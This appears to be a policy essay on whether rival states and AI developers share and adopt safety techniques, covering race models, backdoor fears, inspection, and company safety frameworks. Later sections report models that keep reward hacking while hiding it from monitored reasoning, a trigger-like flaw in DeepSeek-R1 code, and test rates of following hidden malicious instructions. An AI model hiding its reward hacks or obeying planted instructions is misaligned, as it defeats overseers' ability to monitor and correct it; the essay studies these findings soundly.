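The result depends on how many more deployments the developer makes. If a technique halves the risk of each deployment from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, two deployments carry a total risk of 1.99 per cent, almost exactly the original risk. When risks are small, such a technique lowers the total unless the developer at least doubles its deployments. A technique that cut the risk of each deployment from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would leave a total risk of only 0.6 per cent after three deployments. The developer would have to deploy more than ten times to cancel the gain.

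A developer that already deploys everything as soon as it can has little room to respond. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of two states racing for a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it reaches the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe, which gives both states a reason to wait.

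A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than have a disaster, but the higher the enmity, the more risk they will accept to avoid losing. Where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues study the least dangerous one.

They give two numerical examples, one with an enmity of 0.3 and one with 0.6. The overall risks below are calculated from those examples' parameters, for a race in which one state starts a level ahead.

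| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall chance of disaster, low enmity | Overall chance of disaster, high enmity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is low, a safety improvement can raise the overall risk. If the most powerful version carries a 25 per cent risk, it is so dangerous that neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Cutting that version's risk from 25 to 16 per cent therefore raises the overall risk from 4 to 17 per cent. Even cutting it to 6 per cent leaves the overall risk above 4 per cent.

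When enmity is high, both states deploy the most powerful version in every row of the table. This is already the most reckless choice in the model, so each safety improvement makes a disaster less likely.

The two main arguments for withholding safety techniques from a rival are rarely both at their strongest, which is a problem for people who want to withhold them because the rival is hostile. A hostile rival's gains in capability are more threatening, but risk compensation is less likely to cancel the benefit of making its technology safer.

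Stafford and colleagues offer no data for their theory, which assumes that each state knows the other's level of knowledge and the true risk of a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh that points to the same conclusion. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and they can race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high. A technique that lowered the risk could therefore prolong a race that the firms would otherwise have stopped out of fear.

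### Rivals that are behind

Withholding a technique may also help keep a rival behind, which is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that the effect of the less knowledgeable state catching up depends on enmity and on that state's capability. If enmity is moderate or the state is not very capable, it waits, and catching up raises the danger. If enmity is high and the state has a fair chance of winning with what it can already build, it cuts corners. Catching up then lowers the danger, because the state can reach the same performance with a version it understands better.

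Experimental evidence supports part of this argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. They were playing a simplified game, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of what a government or a large company would do.

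Leading Chinese open models are about three months behind American ones on Raschka's measure, so China looks more like a capable competitor than a hopeless one. If enmity is also high, sharing a safety technique that also improves capabilities somewhat could make an accident less likely by helping Chinese developers catch up. But it would also shrink the American lead, and few American officials would accept that trade. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to narrow or widen the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity may do more good, since in their model higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely.

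### What to share instead

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a technique until it reduces the danger substantially, though they do not recommend permanent secrecy. A small improvement may be just enough to persuade a cautious state to deploy the technology. Researchers could also make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one. For AI, this might mean sharing better safeguards for limited agents while withholding those that would make the most autonomous agents seem ready for use.

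RAND prefers risk-management procedures and incident reporting to technical help, but this still leaves American and Chinese experts plenty to discuss without explaining how to train a better model. They could compare their countries' existing risk-management frameworks, or agree on "red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviour that should cause greater concern. They could also discuss commitments to take specific precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and exchange lessons on running a safety institute.

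RAND concedes that some of these topics could encourage a rival to take more risks. A company with a respected risk-management procedure may feel justified in deploying a system it would otherwise have held back. Incident reports are less likely to have this effect. A developer that learns of a fault has a reason to deploy less until it has checked its own systems, as Anthropic did when it paused external security tests of its unreleased models.

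## Why a state may refuse a rival's safety tool

A state may refuse a rival's safety tool even if its officials agree that the danger is real. They may fear that the tool contains a backdoor or a kill switch. They may also fear that installing or inspecting it could let the rival gather intelligence, and that the safety rule it serves could keep the rival ahead. Proof that the tool has no backdoor or kill switch would not address these last two fears.

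### Backdoors and kill switches

The best-known case of a compromised security product is that of Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose cipher machines encrypted diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments but sold many others machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. More than 120 countries bought its equipment. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Neither agency would comment on the report, although officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

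Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Neither Bühler nor most of his colleagues knew of the arrangement, so a customer could have questioned almost anyone at the company and heard a sincere denial. When Bühler later voiced suspicions, the company denied them and took him to court. Distrust of the company's Western connections kept the Soviet Union and China from ever buying the machines, which protected them.

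China's dispute with the American chipmaker Nvidia is more recent and much less clear. It concerns the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explains. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, proposed a bill that would require Nvidia to build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). Reuters reported that Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a separate bill on location checks that month, and in July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring such checks.

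A location check can work by timing. A computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check could help verify an international agreement on AI, but the chip's owner might reasonably call it surveillance. It cannot turn the chip off, though Foster's licensing requirement could have had that effect.

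On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to TRT World, the regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following month Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would also help hackers.

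The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. A proposal to put tracking in future chips is weak evidence that an existing chip has it, although a buyer can learn from the proposal what some of the seller's lawmakers want. Nvidia also could not vouch for what happened to its products after they left the factory. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. In December it reported that Nvidia had developed optional location-checking software for its customers.

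A supplier that runs a safety tool on its own computers can cut off a user's access without a hidden switch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide, according to Wang and Zhang's China Daily commentary, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026). Any laboratory that used one of these models to monitor its own agents would have lost the use of it.

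The June order gives a foreign recipient a good reason to accept only tools that it can run without the supplier's help, though the order was public and so is not evidence of hidden features. Military officials have even more reason to insist on such tools. Pakistan reportedly feared a kill switch in American locks for its nuclear weapons.

### Inspectors who might be spies

American intelligence has used an international inspection as cover. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, and Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying for the United States. American officials said in January 1999 that their help to the commission had served disarmament. In March, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had placed eavesdropping equipment with the inspection teams and used it for three years to listen to the Iraqi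 military, without the commission's knowledge.

Iraq's complaints about spying were justified, but they were also convenient, because it had hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors. The inspectors left in December 1998, and their successors did not enter the country until November 2002.

Inspecting an AI developer could expose even more than searching for weapons. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with this access could learn much about training methods, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. An American company may accept that risk with an American evaluator whom it can sue. A Chinese laboratory would have far less protection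 against an American evaluator, as would an American laboratory against a Chinese one. Amodei has not proposed that the two countries exchange evaluators.

Some Americans think the problem has no solution. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a country willing to cheat learns more from an arms-control treaty than a country that obeys it. They also think proprietary models make effective verification impossible. The trade-off is real, since inspectors who see too little can miss a violation and inspectors who see a lot can steal secrets. But their conclusion is too strong, because they treat every inspection as equally revealing. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals much less than examining how its owner trains a model.

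The Cold War offers a more encouraging example than Iraq. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping to advance arms control. Each country opened the same kind of site to the other, so neither had to accept a risk that the other did not.

The Nvidia dispute shows how a recipient's precautions can worry the supplier in turn. The Chinese regulator required Nvidia to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting materials, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Documents detailed enough to rule out a backdoor could also help a Chinese competitor design a better chip. If Nvidia withholds them for that reason, a Chinese official cannot tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a backdoor.

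### Rules that keep the sharer ahead

Someone can sincerely propose a safety rule that also favours them. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, for example, called for both a slowdown and chip restrictions on China. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprinted Global Times report, quotes his belief that the measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic had also written that it hoped democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028". Chinese readers did not have to guess at this motive, because the company had stated it openly.

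The official reaction came within two days. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times said that the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it did not dismiss the danger itself. At a press conference the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

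China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) objects in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's blog post as White House policy. The objection is fair, since the American government had not adopted the plan. But President Trump was no more reassuring to Beijing than the essay when he played down calls to slow AI on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

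Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims can be consistent. A government may prefer a slowdown that binds every country and still want to hold its rival back until there is one. But if China cooperated, it would be slowing its own work while also going without chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the problem in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News: if the United States wants help on safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

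The suspicion predates Amodei's essay. In July, Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) criticised Americans who regard AI as a weapon, because they assume security comes only from technological monopoly. The suspicion also extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts often look for a coordinated plot and underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Sincerity would not help much here, however, because a person can sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that China should stay behind.

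Chinese critics think a common speed limit would preserve the American lead, but some American critics fear it would destroy that lead. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international AI rules because it is behind and plans to break them while Americans obey. Both sides could be right, because a limit that both countries obeyed would tend to keep the leader in front, while one that only the leader obeyed would let the follower catch up. The outcome would depend on whether each country could verify the other's compliance, and verification raises the fear of spying again.

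Despite the angry exchange over the essay, both governments were willing to talk. After Xi's visit to the United States later in September, China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including those already public. A state can receive such a warning without installing anything, letting anyone in or accepting any limit on its progress, so a warning raises the three fears much less than a tool would.

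### American and allied suspicion of Chinese models

Western governments have similar fears about Chinese AI. Within a few weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority had ordered a block on the company's app, Taiwan had told government agencies not to use it, and Australia had banned it from government devices. South Korea suspended new downloads, and several American agencies and states imposed their own bans. China's foreign ministry replied that the government would never require a company to collect or store data illegally, and accused foreign governments of politicising trade and technology.

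The evidence is strongest for how DeepSeek's app handles data. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored users' information in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had used that company's services to improve the app and had stopped the transfers. This is reason enough for a ministry to keep official business off the app, although it does not prove that Chinese intelligence read anyone's prompts.

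These findings have little bearing on a downloaded DeepSeek model. If a user runs it on computers cut off from the internet, the model cannot send prompts to China, and DeepSeek cannot switch it off. The remaining worry is how the model itself behaves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government testing body, compared several DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025.

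| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents facing hidden malicious instructions | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models |
| Openly malicious requests, using a common trick to get round safeguards | The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent, against 8 per cent for the American models |
| Misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

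These results support a decision not to give a DeepSeek agent access to sensitive systems. Poor safety training and political censorship would explain them as well as a backdoor would, so they do not reveal one. The testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad. Howard Lutnick, who led the department, presented the results as a victory for American AI. The department's interest does not make the measurements wrong, and outsiders can repeat many of the tests because the models are open-weight.

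In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a finding that looks more like a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A saboteur might plant this kind of trigger. CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line had accidentally taught it to behave worse around certain words, but the flawed code would be dangerous to the user in either case.

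Dodge and Hochberg also cite evidence about the Chinese state's intentions. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in roughly four cases. The attack is a good reason to expect hostile intelligence work from Beijing, but it is not evidence against Chinese models, since the hackers used an American one.

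Suspicion has since spread from apps to hardware. The Trump administration was drafting a ban on Chinese data-centre devices, according to an August 2026 Reuters headline listed by the Hoover Institution. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference on July 16, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV complained that The Economist had called China's open-source AI a trap. One possible trap is dependence, since Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting overseas access to some models, according to Hsu in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*. Foreigners could still use the models they had already downloaded, but they could lose access to newer and safer versions.

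### Why an assurance carries little weight

Suppose that Chinese officials think an American safety tool has a 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and the American agency that made it says that it is clean. An honest agency would say this, and so would a dishonest one, so the officials have learned nothing and should still put the chance at 10 per cent. The general rule is

odds of a backdoor after = odds before × (chance that a dishonest sharer would do this ÷ chance that an honest sharer would)

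A bare assurance makes the fraction in brackets equal to 1. To change the officials' minds, the agency has to do something that a dishonest agency would find harder to do. For example, it could hand over the full source code and let Chinese engineers build the tool themselves. If 90 per cent of honest sharers would agree to this but only 30 per cent of dishonest ones, the fraction is one third. The odds that the agency is dishonest then fall from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 3.6 per cent.

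Access to the source code could be enough to change a state's decision. Suppose a clean tool would bring the state a benefit of 10 and a compromised one would do it 200 in harm. The state should then refuse the tool whenever the chance of a backdoor exceeds about 5 per cent, and accept it if inspecting the code brings the chance below that level, which a bare assurance may not do. These numbers are invented, but a loss much larger than the benefit is realistic for a tool used inside a national AI programme.

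Past deception raises officials' starting estimate of the chance that a rival's tool has been tampered with. Officials who had never heard of Crypto AG, or of distrusted encryption standards such as Dual_EC_DRBG, might start at 1 per cent and accept the tool at once, while those who know this history may start at 10 per cent and refuse it, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. Their refusal is reasonable given what they know, but it also means going without sound tools. If their estimate is accurate, nine out of ten of the tools they reject have not been tampered with.

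### When refusal also helps local industry

A government can gain from refusing a foreign product even if the product is safe. After the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. But in January 2026, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, by several of its largest technology companies. This would have been a strange decision if officials had believed that Nvidia's chips in general contained kill switches. The alleged backdoor was not their only consideration. They may have thought the risk acceptable for commercial use or decided that Chinese companies needed the computing power.

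American policy has similarly mixed motives. According to ABC News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China. A ban on Chinese models would help American companies fill that gap whether or not the banned models were dangerous. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the same point about Anthropic, which faces growing competition from Chinese open models and would benefit from restrictions on their makers.

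An outsider can partly tell whether a government is refusing a tool for security or to protect an industry by looking at how it treats comparable products. A government worried about security should test domestic tools for the same faults and relax its ban for uses that expose nothing important. One that mainly wants to protect its industry will tend to ban foreign products when a local substitute appears. A sharer can sometimes satisfy both kinds of government by offering a design instead of a finished tool, as the United States did with its early nuclear locks. The recipient's engineers can then build the tool, and its companies can sell it.

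## What makes a developer adopt safety work from elsewhere

Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because it needed something that worked, even though several Western governments were restricting Chinese AI at the time. People who think developers adopt only what benefits them would expect this choice. In their view, a safety technique's usefulness to the developer matters much more than its origin.

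### The adopter's decision

A developer that considers only its own interests should adopt a technique when

b + v > c

Here *b* is the developer's own gain, such as fewer accidents or a better product; *v* is the gain from satisfying the law, customers, insurers or the public; and *c* is the safety cost.

Suppose a technique would prevent harm worth 100, of which the developer would bear only 8 and customers and strangers would bear the rest. Using the technique would delay a product at a cost of 20. Without outside pressure, the developer ignores the technique because 20 exceeds 8, although society would be 80 better off with it. Now suppose a law sets a fine of 30 for leaving the technique out, and regulators have an even chance of noticing. The expected fine is 15, so leaving the technique out would cost the developer 23 (8 + 15), which is more than the 20 it would cost to adopt it. Courts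 could achieve the same result without a fine by making the developer pay for at least 21 of the 100.

A developer's share of the harm from its model varies a great deal. Ma reports that MiniMax strengthened its own defences after testing M4, and the company gets most of the benefit from this. It would get much less of the benefit from a safeguard against strangers misusing downloaded weights. A government running a national programme bears more of the harm than a company does, because most of the victims may be its own citizens. But it has no customers to lose and may exempt itself from its own regulations.

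Foreign markets can put outside pressure on developers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies may cooperate with firms in rival countries to make their products work together and to keep access to important markets. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to add pressure through public embarrassment by grading companies' safety practices. Embarrassment doesn't always work. xAI answered the institute's previous survey but not the 2026 one, and its grade fell from D to F.

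Delay can be a large part of the burden of safety work. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. Two months is about two-thirds of the lead that public American models had over Chinese open ones on Raschka's measure. The same safety work is also a heavier burden for a small company. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI propose.

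Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model mathematically how a race affects this decision. Each developer either follows safety precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, but a developer that skips precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster that makes it lose its winnings. If the prize is much larger than everything else at stake, two careful developers do better than two careless ones whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But developers who imitate whoever is doing best tend to become careful only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

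If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careful developer loses to a careless one. This range would be wider if the model counted harm to outsiders. Han and colleagues also found that reciprocity, in which a developer starts out careful and then copies its opponent's last move, did not help.

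Penalties that slow careless developers can help, and so can rewards that speed up careful ones. Unlike rewards, penalties may also hold back development that was worth the risk. Han and colleagues mention exchanging knowledge and staff as possible rewards, so a laboratory could in principle offer its know-how to competitors that take precautions. Their model is not based on data from AI companies.

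### Fit, staff, evidence and dependence

A technique takes more work to adopt if it doesn't fit the recipient's systems. An alarm on outgoing traffic works in almost any data centre, whereas a tool that reads a model's internal workings may need rebuilding for each new design. Most published methods also need staff who can use them, so a company without a safety team has to hire one first. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, while its reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated teams.

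Doubt about whether a technique will work on a developer's own models reduces its expected benefit. Suppose a technique costs 20 and is worth 30 if it works, but the developer is only 60 per cent confident that it will, because the published experiments used a competitor's model. The expected benefit is 18, which is less than the cost, so the developer should not adopt it on this evidence. If a trial costing 1 would settle the question, the developer should run it, because the expected profit is 0.6 × (30 − 20) − 1 = 5. Developers are therefore more likely to adopt methods they can test cheaply on their own models. Joint testing could provide similar evidence where competition law allows it.

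A developer may also hesitate to depend on a competitor for something like a monitoring tool, because the competitor could raise the price, withdraw the tool, or use it to learn what the developer is building. Developers can often avoid this problem by copying the idea and building their own version.

### Training from human and AI feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in June 2017, but it remained mostly a research method for several years. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

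Developers adopted RLHF quickly after that. Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in April 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Meta used the method for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba reported using it for its Qwen models that September. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, lists human preference data among the model's training material.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so in December 2022 Anthropic published a variant called Constitutional AI. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace many of the human ratings. A year later, Google's paper on the first Gemini models described a recipe for safety data "loosely inspired" by this method, with Google's own content policies as the principles. Part of that paper appears in HackerNoon's *Gemini a family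 of highly capable multimodal models responsible deployment*. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported using the constitutional approach for its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback.

Google and DeepSeek needed only Anthropic's paper to adopt its method, and they could choose their own rules. Being able to choose the rules is especially useful to a Chinese company, because China's government requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

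RLHF spread widely only after OpenAI had shown that it made a better product, which supports the view that developers adopt safety work when it benefits them commercially. But because RLHF also made models much more capable, it is a poor guide to how widely developers will adopt techniques that only reduce danger, which they have much less reason to use.

### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and it committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Z.ai and the French company Mistral, promised to publish similar frameworks by February 2025.

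Chinese companies and officials developed their own versions of safety commitments and guidance. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that covered testing and transparency. A national standards committee, TC260, also published guidance, which it has updated every year since 2024. The latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists preventing loss of control among its principles and has appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents. The foreword warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and asks whether this could become too fast for humans to control.

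These commitments did not quickly lead to company frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The Seoul deadline for Z.ai and Mistral had passed more than a year earlier.

DeepSeek published a summary of its first risk policy on 3 December 2026. Liu reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with models already available.

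| Level | Capability of the new model | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and proof that the remaining risk is well short of DeepSeek's red lines |

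Before DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it will test the model without its server-side safeguards, because users who download the weights do not get those safeguards. This sensibly adapts an idea that began with companies that keep their weights private.

The levels depend on what competitors have released. If another company published a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could reply that its release would then add little danger, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the standard. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised a similar objection to OpenAI's framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

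DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the headings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They also match the four main risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for advanced models, and DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk". The company may have wanted to satisfy European regulators, or it may have just borrowed a useful list. Either way, distrust of foreign institutions did not stop it from using similar categories.

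### Penalising written reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that if training penalises a model for writing down its intention to cheat, the model may keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

The finding soon reached OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's recent advice against this kind of training came up when the podcast The Cognitive Revolution interviewed Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5, for its episode *Scaling "Thinking"*. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum later gave its members similar advice.

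Google published its own evidence in October 2026. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage, which describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking rose by 26 per cent during the run, while words associated with it became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model hid rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. A competitor's finding took about 19 months to appear in Google's safety report with supporting data from Google's own training.

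Accepting the finding did not prevent mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from around April 2026, describes how Anthropic let its training graders see the model's reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. The post estimates that noticing the problem would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks.

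That is a tiny safety cost for Anthropic, so cost alone cannot explain the failure. Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk reports, which made the check less valuable to it. The post also speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Commenters disagreed about the damage. One argued that the reasoning would have made no difference to the scores on the affected tasks, while others thought a grader might well have penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat.

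The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built an automated detector and found that it had made the mistake too, which it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was already public. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

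Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer adds that an effect too weak for OpenAI's tests to detect could still matter over a very large training run, and that OpenAI left out the size of the run because it is commercially sensitive. OpenAI accidentally graded its models' chains of thought even though it had discovered the danger of doing so and had a policy against it. Since neither distrust nor ignorance can explain that mistake, a rival could easily make it too, even if it fully believed the finding.

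### Adoption on paper and in practice

Other companies have also broken public promises. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in Seoul to disclose such information. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, and it published a card later that month.

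*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, December 2025) summarised the Future of Life Institute's assessment of eight developers. The institute found some improvement in risk assessment, but the companies' practices still fell well short of their promises. Its next assessment, in July 2026, covered nine developers.

| Developer | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Published framework by 3 June 2026 | Grade for risk assessment |
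|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | F |

A published framework does not guarantee good practice. xAI has one but scored below two Chinese companies that had none, and reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. Even OpenAI, which the institute ranked first for risk assessment, said some external testing finished only after its staff were using the model widely.

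The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had introduced the pledge, so it had no reason to suspect a foreign trick. The companies more likely backed away because a pause would hurt them more as the race got closer, as the adopter's inequality would predict.

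The grades partly measure openness, because the institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. SemiAnalysis's count of published Chinese safety tests is also hard to interpret. China Economic Review reports that only nine of the 857 models had published results at or before launch, but a count that large must include many minor versions. Chinese rules also require companies to give the regulator security assessments of public chatbots, so officials may see unpublished results.

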